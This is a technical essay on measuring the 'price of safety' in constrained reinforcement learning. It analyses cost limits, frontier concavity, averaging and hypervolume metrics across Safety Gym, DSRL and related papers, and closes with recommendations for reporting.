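An algorithm that trains perfectly may still lose return because its designers replaced the original constraint with a more cautious one. In *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment*, Wang, Kawano and colleagues (2026) study treatments in which a patient's condition must stay within a safe region throughout, with at least a chosen probability. Clinicians can examine the patient and change the treatment only a limited number of times, so Wang and colleagues replace this requirement with a stricter condition that applies only at those examinations. They prove that a suitably strict condition keeps the patient safe between examinations with high probability.

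The stricter condition can also exclude some treatment plans that would have been safe. If V′(d) is the best attainable return under it, the constrained agent's shortfall becomes

S_d = [V(d) − V′(d)] + [V′(d) − J_R(π_d)]

The first bracketed term is the return lost to the approximation. Better training can't recover this loss, but more data might if they allow a less conservative condition.

Restricting the available plans has the same effect. Wang and colleagues let their algorithm choose the time of the next visit and report, for several training methods, both better safety and more effective treatment than with evenly spaced visits. A study that fixed the schedule in advance would therefore have included the loss from the schedule in its price of safety, and readers could easily have attributed that loss to the safety limit.

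### What a better optimiser changes

If researchers improve only the training algorithm, the frontier V stays where it is, so any gain in return at the same cost must come from a smaller shortfall. Mani, Pequignot and colleagues (2026), in *SHAPO*, tested a change of this kind. Ordinary policy updates use the gradient at the network's current weights. SHAPO proceeds differently:

1. It finds a small change to the policy that would make performance worse.
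2. It computes the gradient at that slightly worse policy.
3. It applies the resulting update to the original policy.

The purpose is to make the agent more careful where it has little data. In a simplified case with normally distributed actions and a perturbation size of 0.1, the paper's formula makes an action three standard deviations from the average contribute about 30 per cent more than usual to the update if it turned out badly, and 24 per cent less if it turned out well. Rare accidents therefore influence the policy more than rare successes. For an action only one standard deviation from the average, the contribution hardly changes.

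Researchers added SHAPO to CPO, CRPO and two other constrained algorithms on four tasks, with five seeds per result, and tuned only the two settings that SHAPO introduces. This improved return, safety or both. They also ran a PID Lagrangian method with several starting values of the multiplier, which produce different combinations of return and cost, and SHAPO improved the trade-off for every starting value. The tasks had not changed, so the original measured curve of return against cost can't have been the true frontier.

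On the two Safety Gym tasks, however, Mani and colleagues plot the average cost per step over all of training, including accidents under early policies, while V(d) concerns only the cost of the final policy. An algorithm that learns to avoid hazards sooner would move the curve even if its final policy were no better. The extra tuning may also have given the SHAPO versions a small advantage.

A better optimiser can lower or raise the measured price of safety. If only the constrained agent uses it, S_d shrinks and the price falls. If the unconstrained baseline uses it too, S_0 may also shrink, which pushes the price back up. In the three-route example, improving the baseline from 80 to 95 points and the constrained agent from 60 to 68 would raise the measured price from 20 points to 27, even though both agents are closer to their best possible returns.

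## Whether one number can summarise the price

Papers and readers often reduce the price of safety to a single figure, such as the 76 per cent that follows from Safety Gym's average scores. The argument against doing so is short:

1. The price varies widely over the limits that a designer might reasonably choose.
2. Nothing in the benchmark determines which of those limits is right.
3. A price quoted without its limit is therefore not a property of the task.

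If both premises are true, the conclusion follows, because a task that does not specify the limit does not determine the price. The formal definition of a CMDP includes the limit d, so one could argue that PointGoal with a limit of 10 and PointGoal with a limit of 25 are different tasks. Even then, a reader needs the limit to know which task the price describes.

### How much the price varies

Researchers' choices give some idea of which limits are reasonable. On Safety-Gymnasium tasks alone, they have used 0, 10, 20, 25, 40 and 80, among others. In the three-route example, no policy can meet a limit of zero, and the lowest possible price is 60 per cent at a limit of 10, 30 per cent at 25, 17 per cent at 40 and 6 per cent at 80.

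Trained agents show the same kind of variation on some tasks. Spoor and colleagues found that tightening the limit from 25 to 10 reduced the PointGoal agent's return by 71 per cent. In Li, Ruan and Geng's results for HalfCheetah, however, the price changed little, from about 63 per cent with a limit of 5 to 60 per cent with a limit of 20. The first premise is therefore true of some tasks and doubtful for others, and a researcher who has tested only one limit cannot know which kind their task is.

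Where the price hardly changes, a single figure looks adequate as long as it comes with the range of limits it covers. On a true frontier, however, the price can be nearly constant over a wide range only if it is also low. It has to reach zero at C_0, the cost of the best unconstrained policy, and a concave frontier cannot get steeper on the way there. If p(d) is the lowest possible price at limit d, then for any two limits d_1 < d_2 below C_0,

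p(d_2) ≤ (p(d_1) − p(d_2)) × (C_0 − d_2) / (d_2 − d_1)

If C_0 is 100 and the price falls by only one percentage point as the limit rises from 25 to 50, the price at 50 can be at most 2 per cent. A measured price that is high but barely changes with the limit is therefore a sign that training has failed somewhere.

HalfCheetah seems to be such a case. Measured against Ji and colleagues' PPO agent, the price for Spoor and colleagues' gradient-ascent agent was 61 per cent at a limit of 25 and 58 per cent at 400. But the PPO agent's cost cannot exceed 1,000, the number of steps in an episode. A robot that chose at random between the agent trained at 25 (2,746 points at a cost of 22) and the PPO agent (7,014 points) could therefore use the PPO agent in at least 39 per cent of episodes and keep its average cost at 400. It would earn about 4,400 points, a price of 37 per cent or less. The two studies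 trained their agents differently, but if their rewards are on the same scale, the steady price of about 60 per cent reflects the algorithm rather than the task.

### What could determine the limit

The people who build the benchmarks give the second premise good support. In Safety Gym, the designer chooses the limit, and Ray and colleagues suggest studying agents that move to an environment with the same task but different safety requirements, which would make no sense if the task determined the requirement. Tomilin and colleagues describe the safety bound in CRAX as adjustable and as a way to change a task's difficulty, and a limit chosen for that purpose is not a safety requirement.

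If every paper used a cost limit of 25 by convention, readers could compare results directly even when a paper did not state its limit. They still could not assume that the price at 25 would apply to a robot in use. *Conditional Sequence Modeling for Safe Reinforcement Learning* points out that a system rarely has a single safety requirement, because different deployments can impose different limits.

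Zero is the least arbitrary candidate. Recordings of human players give a rough idea of the price there. Papadopoulos and Vouros (2026), in *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints*, had people steer the robots by keyboard on four Safety-Gymnasium tasks and recorded 40 episodes of each, all with a cost of zero. The table compares the average human return with that of unconstrained SAC:

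| Task | SAC's return | SAC's cost | Human return at zero cost | Price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 27.47 | 49 | 11.39 | 59% |
| PointCircle2 | 58.81 | 392 | 24.28 | 59% |
| CarButton1 | 19.49 | 299 | 14.11 | 28% |
| CarPush2 | 1.50 | 245 | 7.46 | −397% |

If the recorded episodes are typical, a limit of zero is feasible on all four tasks and still allows useful work. The last row reflects SAC's poor performance more than the effect of safety, since the human drivers pushed the box far better than SAC did even with no limit. These prices are for a limit of zero, which is right only for designers who can accept no violations; others would give up performance for more caution than they need.

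### The saturation argument

The best reason for using a single limit comes from Ray and colleagues, who describe a saturation point, a cost below which further reductions bring no useful gain in safety. They see a limit that marks this point as an advantage over multi-objective reinforcement learning, which treats safety as one more quantity to trade off and has no standard equivalent of the limit.

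Suppose they are right about some real system, and saturation occurs at a cost of 25. A designer then has no reason to choose a limit below 25, because the robot would lose return without doing less harm. The designer could still choose a limit of 40, where the robot does more harm but also earns more. To settle on 25, the designer also has to regard any harm above the saturation point as unacceptable, whatever the gain in return. Together, these two claims fix the limit, and the designer needs to know the price at that limit. If the three-route robot worked on such a site, its operator would need to know that safety reduces the return by 30 per cent. The price at 10 or 80 would matter in practice only if the requirement itself were negotiable.

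The same reasoning would apply to a benchmark limit if someone showed how harm in the benchmark depends on cost, that harm levels off near 25 steps, and that more than 25 is intolerable. Ray and colleagues don't offer such evidence for Safety Gym's hazards, which are simplified versions of practical problems in robotics. They also apply the limit of 25 to 18 tasks that mix hazards, fragile vases and moving obstacles, and harm is unlikely to level off at the same number in all of them.

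Another part of Ray and colleagues' paper fits poorly with saturation at 25. They measure safety during training by counting every cost, not only the excess over the limit, because "equal sums of costs typically correspond to equal amounts of safety risk". If so, going from 25 unsafe steps to 15 reduces risk as much as going from 35 to 25. The two passages don't strictly contradict each other, since this one is about accidents during training and the saturation point is about the requirement on the agent. But the hazards and the units are the same, and it is hard to see why a step in a hazard would matter below the limit in one case and not in the other.

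If harm is proportional to cost, a designer can sometimes use the shape of the frontier to choose a limit. Let w be the return that a designer would give up to avoid one unit of cost. The best policy then maximises return minus w times cost. In the three-route example, the middle route is best for any w between 0.286 and 2. Designers anywhere in this sevenfold range would all choose a cost of 30, where the price is 20 per cent. A price at a sharp kink is a better summary than a price at an arbitrary limit, because many designers would choose the kink. On a nearly straight frontier, such as PointButton's, a small difference in w could move the choice from one end to the other.

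### Ratios and slopes

Some researchers try to avoid choosing a limit by combining cost and return in one score. Papadopoulos and Vouros divide the percentage reduction in cost by the percentage loss of return, both measured against unconstrained SAC:

ρ = [(C_0 − C) / C_0] / [(R_0 − R) / R_0]

Here C and R are the agent's cost and return, and C_0 and R_0 are now those of the baseline. They interpret a higher ρ as a more efficient safety mechanism. Perfectly trained agents in the three-route example would score as follows:

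| Limit | Reduction in cost | Loss of return | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 35% | 10% | 3.5 |
| 30 | 70% | 20% | 3.5 |
| 25 | 75% | 30% | 2.5 |
| 10 | 90% | 60% | 1.5 |
| 5 | 95% | 70% | about 1.4 |

The ratio ρ is the same at limits of 65 and 30, although the price doubles and the cost falls by more than half. Below 30 it drops steadily. Apart from a scaling factor, ρ is the inverse of the average slope between the agent's point and the baseline's. Because of concavity, that slope cannot fall as the limit tightens, so ρ cannot rise. Choosing the limit with the highest ratio therefore means choosing one of the loosest. The ratio also depends on where the reward scale has its zero, as every percentage of return does.

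Papadopoulos and Vouros use the ratio to compare algorithms that learn safe behaviour from the human recordings without seeing any costs. One of them is their own SafeQIL, which assigns low values to situations unlike those in the recordings. SAC-GAIL trains an agent to behave so that a classifier can't tell it from the human drivers. ICRL infers a constraint from the recordings and then obeys it, and they ran it with two sets of training settings. On CarPush2, some of the results were:

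| Agent | Return | Cost | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-GAIL | 0.76 | 88 | 1.30 |
| ICRL (better settings) | 1.15 | 179 | 1.16 |
| SafeQIL | −0.62 | 57 | 0.54 |
| Human drivers | 7.46 | 0 | −0.25 |

The paper does not give a ratio for the human drivers, but one can be calculated from its figures. The human drivers had the highest return and no cost, yet their ratio is the lowest in the table, because a gain in return makes the denominator negative. ICRL's agent scores more than twice as high as SafeQIL's but incurs three times the cost. On PointCircle2, the two versions of ICRL both have a ratio of 1.06, although one has a return of 28 and a cost of 178 and the other has a return of 8 and a cost of 34.

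Papadopoulos and Vouros acknowledge part of the problem, saying that SafeQIL would be the better choice on CarPush2 where strict safety matters more than the task. They also calculate a pessimistic ratio, which adds one standard deviation to each cost and subtracts one from each return. That puts SafeQIL ahead of ICRL, whose results varied more, but still behind SAC-GAIL. On CarButton1 it reverses the order of the top two, with SAC-GAIL falling from 0.68 to 0.34 and SafeQIL from 0.64 to 0.39. A reader who saw only one version of the ratio couldn't tell how close the comparison was.

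If two agents have the same cost, and both their cost and their returns are below the baseline's, the ratio ranks them by return. It is then harmless but adds nothing to the raw figures.

The marginal price is a more meaningful number, but it describes only one point on the curve. In the three-route example, it is 2 at every limit between 5 and 30, seven times its value above 30. Over the same range, the price falls from 70 to 20 per cent. Someone who knew only that the marginal price was 2 could not tell whether the robot was giving up a quarter of its return or two-thirds.

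### Averaging over several limits

Averaging prices over a few limits uses more than one point on the curve. Liu and colleagues introduced the best-known protocol of this kind for DSRL, their benchmark for agents that learn from recorded data. They test each algorithm at three limits, with three random seeds per limit and 20 evaluation episodes per agent. They then average the normalised return and, separately, the cost divided by the limit. An algorithm counts as safe on a task if the second average is below 1. Liu and colleagues compare the procedure to the area under a curve, a common way to score a classifier over many decision thresholds.

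Averaging over three cost limits is meant to reward algorithms that cope with different requirements, and it does this better than testing at one limit. The average is much less useful as a measure of the price of safety, because it depends on which three limits are chosen. DSRL uses 10, 20 and 40 for its Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive driving tasks, and 20, 40 and 80 for its Safety-Gymnasium tasks. In the three-route example, the mean price is about 39 per cent over the first set and 21 per cent over the second.

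Later papers that use these tasks have departed from the original limits. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* sets a single limit of 10 on Safety-Gymnasium tasks and 5 on the others, following an earlier paper. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *FAWAC*, keep the average over 10, 20 and 40 for their main results on Bullet-Safety-Gym. For a second set of experiments they use a limit of 20 and delete 90 per cent of the recordings with a cost of 30 or less, so that most of the remaining data show high returns and unsafe behaviour. *Semi-gradient DICE for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows learning curves for Safety-Gymnasium tasks at a limit of 40. Applying each choice to the three-route robot shows how much the convention matters:

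| Limits | Where they come from | Mean lowest possible price |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive | 70% |
| 10 | the same paper, Safety-Gymnasium | 60% |
| 20 | Koirala and colleagues, filtered recordings | 40% |
| 10, 20, 40 | Liu and colleagues, Bullet-Safety-Gym and MetaDrive | 39% |
| 25 | Ray and colleagues | 30% |
| 20, 40, 80 | Liu and colleagues, Safety-Gymnasium | 21% |
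| 40 | *Semi-gradient DICE* | 17% |

Changing the limits also affects which algorithms count as safe. CDT is an early transformer method that takes a target return and a target cost as inputs. In Liu and colleagues' tests, with results averaged over limits of 10, 20 and 40, it was safe on five of the eight Bullet-Safety-Gym tasks. In a separate paper that used a limit of 5, it was safe on two. The experiments were different, so the limit may not account for the whole difference. A simpler algorithm that imitates all the recordings gives a clearer comparison because it never uses the limit. Its average return on these tasks was similar in both papers (0.64 and 0.72), but its average cost rose from 3.4 times the limit to 10.6 times. If an agent's cost stayed the same, the change in limits alone would multiply the reported figure by 3.4, slightly more than the observed increase of about 3.1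 times.

As well as hiding a violation at one limit, an average can hide the fact that an agent takes no notice of the limit at all. If its cost is C at all three limits, the average multiple is

(C/10 + C/20 + C/40) / 3 = C/17.1

so the agent counts as safe with any cost up to 17.1, even though that breaks the limit of 10. This may have happened with Koirala and colleagues' algorithm. They evaluated it against all three limits but trained it with one, a limit of 7.32 on discounted cost. On a task in which a ball rolls in circles, one version had an average multiple of 0.78. If the cost was the same in all three comparisons, it was about 13.4, which exceeds the strictest limit by a third.

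*Semi-gradient DICE* compares several algorithms at three cost limits and finds that some had a higher cost when the limit was stricter. The cost of the paper's own algorithm fell as the limit did. A single average over the three limits would not show this difference.

Two tasks with the same mean price can also have very different prices at a given limit. Suppose that the prices at limits of 10, 20 and 40 are 60, 40 and 17 per cent on one task and 41, 39 and 37 per cent on another, so that both average 39 per cent. A designer who needs a limit of 10 gives up nearly half as much again on the first task as on the second, but one who can accept a limit of 40 gives up less than half as much.

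### Area and hypervolume

Averaging the price over every limit in a range, instead of over three, avoids picking individual limits. This average is the area under the price curve divided by the width of the range. For the three-route robot, it is 19 per cent over limits from 5 to 100. Stopping at 50 raises it to 33 per cent, and continuing to 200 lowers it to about 9 per cent because the price is zero at every limit above 100.

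The mean price depends on how the limits are spaced as well as on their range. DSRL's limits double from one to the next, which suggests that its designers thought in terms of ratios. On a logarithmic scale, where going from 5 to 10 counts as much as going from 50 to 100, the mean price over the same range of 5 to 100 is 36 per cent, nearly twice the 19 per cent on the ordinary scale for the same robot and frontier.

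All these summaries are weighted averages of the form

Σ w(d) p(d), with weights w(d) that add up to 1

or the corresponding integral. Quoting the price at 25 puts all the weight on 25. DSRL's protocol gives a third to each of three limits, and the logarithmic average gives each limit a weight proportional to 1/d. A researcher who switches from a single limit to an area still has to choose, but now chooses a set of weights, and readers are less likely to notice that choice.

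The weights sometimes have a good basis. A manufacturer might know that half its customers require a limit of 10 and the other half accept 40. The expected price for the three-route robot is then about 39 per cent, which the manufacturer could use to forecast how much work its robots will do. But each customer will face a price of either 60 or 17 per cent. Benchmarks also don't specify what share of users would need each limit.

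The standard summary in multi-objective reinforcement learning is the hypervolume. *PA2D-MORL* (2026) defines it as the volume between a reference point and the non-dominated policies in a set. When return and cost are the only objectives, this volume is an area. Each policy contributes a rectangle that stretches from its cost to the reference cost and from the reference return to its return, and overlapping parts count once. *Probe-then-Commit Multi-Objective Bandits* (2026) describes the hypervolume as preference-free, because it does not require choosing how much cost a unit of return is worth. The reference point only has to be worse than everything attainable.

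That leaves plenty of room for choice. Take two agents on the three-route frontier, a cautious one with a cost of 10 and a return of 40, and a bolder one with a cost of 65 and a return of 90. The reference points in this table are all worse than any of the three routes:

| Reference cost | Reference return | Cautious agent | Bolder agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 105 | 0 | 95 × 40 = 3,800 | 40 × 90 = 3,600 |
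| 120 | 0 | 110 × 40 = 4,400 | 55 × 90 = 4,950 |
| 120 | −50 | 110 × 90 = 9,900 | 55 × 140 = 7,700 |

Raising the reference cost from 105 to 120 puts the bolder agent ahead on hypervolume, and then lowering the reference return by 50 puts the cautious one ahead again. If random mixtures of policies are allowed, as they are in *Probe-then-Commit*, the hypervolume of the whole frontier is the area between V(d) and the reference return, from the lowest attainable cost up to the reference cost. This area equals the average gap between V(d) and the reference return, with equal weight on every unit of cost in that range, multiplied by the width of the range. Hypervolume includes no unconstrained baseline, so it can't measure how much the limit reduces return.

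Hypervolume has one property that makes it suitable for comparing algorithms. If one set of policies dominates another, its hypervolume is larger, as *PA2D-MORL* notes, and this is true for any valid reference point. More generally, if one algorithm's curve lies above another's at every limit, any weighted average with positive weights will rank the two correctly. The weights affect the ranking only when the curves cross, and a reader has to see the curves to know whether they do. Alongside hypervolume, *PA2D-MORL* uses a measure of how densely the policies cover the frontier, and *Probe-then-Commit* uses the loss under a stated preference.

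### What a sufficient report contains

Readers can work out the price for their own purposes only if a report gives the curve, meaning the return and cost of trained agents at several cost limits. This need not require extra training, because anyone who follows DSRL's protocol already has results at three limits and could report them separately instead of averaging them.

Any price quoted from the curve needs its cost limit, the name of the algorithm used, and the return and cost of the unconstrained baseline alongside it. The baseline's cost shows how far the limit forces the agent to change, and lets readers check for a flat, high price like HalfCheetah's. If a better baseline becomes available, readers can recalculate the price from the raw returns.

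A report of the price should include the constrained agent's achieved cost, because that cost can be above or below the limit. *Co2PO* (2026), a paper on teams of agents, defines an unusually thorough set of measures: the final return and cost, the highest average cost at any checkpoint during training, the fraction of evaluation episodes that exceed the limit, and the best return at any checkpoint that met the limit. The fraction of episodes over the limit is particularly useful because the constraint applies only to the average cost. The best return at a checkpoint that met the limit is more likely to mislead because it favours lucky results.

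The achieved cost should be that of a policy someone could use. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Hybrid Action Spaces* (2026) reports both the final policy's results and averages over the last five checkpoints, and it warns that the averages don't establish that any single policy meets the limit. The warning matters because, in the paper's learning curves for a parking task with a limit of 2, costs repeatedly exceeded 100 and stayed above the limit for roughly the last 80,000 steps of training.

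Papers should report the spread over seeds for both return and cost, ideally by plotting a point for each seed, because the average cost can be within the limit even when some agents far exceed it.

The last item is the local slope, which helps readers estimate the price when their limit differs a little from the one in the report. Suppose a report on the three-route robot gives prices of 30 per cent at a limit of 25 and 10 per cent at 65. Concavity alone implies that the price at 40 is at most 22.5 per cent. If the report also states that, around 65, the price falls by 0.286 percentage points for each unit increase in the limit, the price at 40 must be at least 17.1 per cent, which is also its true value. For trained agents these bounds are only approximate, because the measured points may lie below the frontier.

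Researchers can estimate the slope from neighbouring points on the curve, which is more reliable than taking it from a multiplier that the training code may have rescaled. The estimate is noisy if the points are too close together. If returns have a standard deviation of 10 points over ten seeds at each limit, the slope between two limits five units apart has a standard error of about 0.9 points per unit of cost. With limits 20 units apart, the standard error falls to about 0.2, but the estimate is more likely to straddle a kink and average two different slopes.
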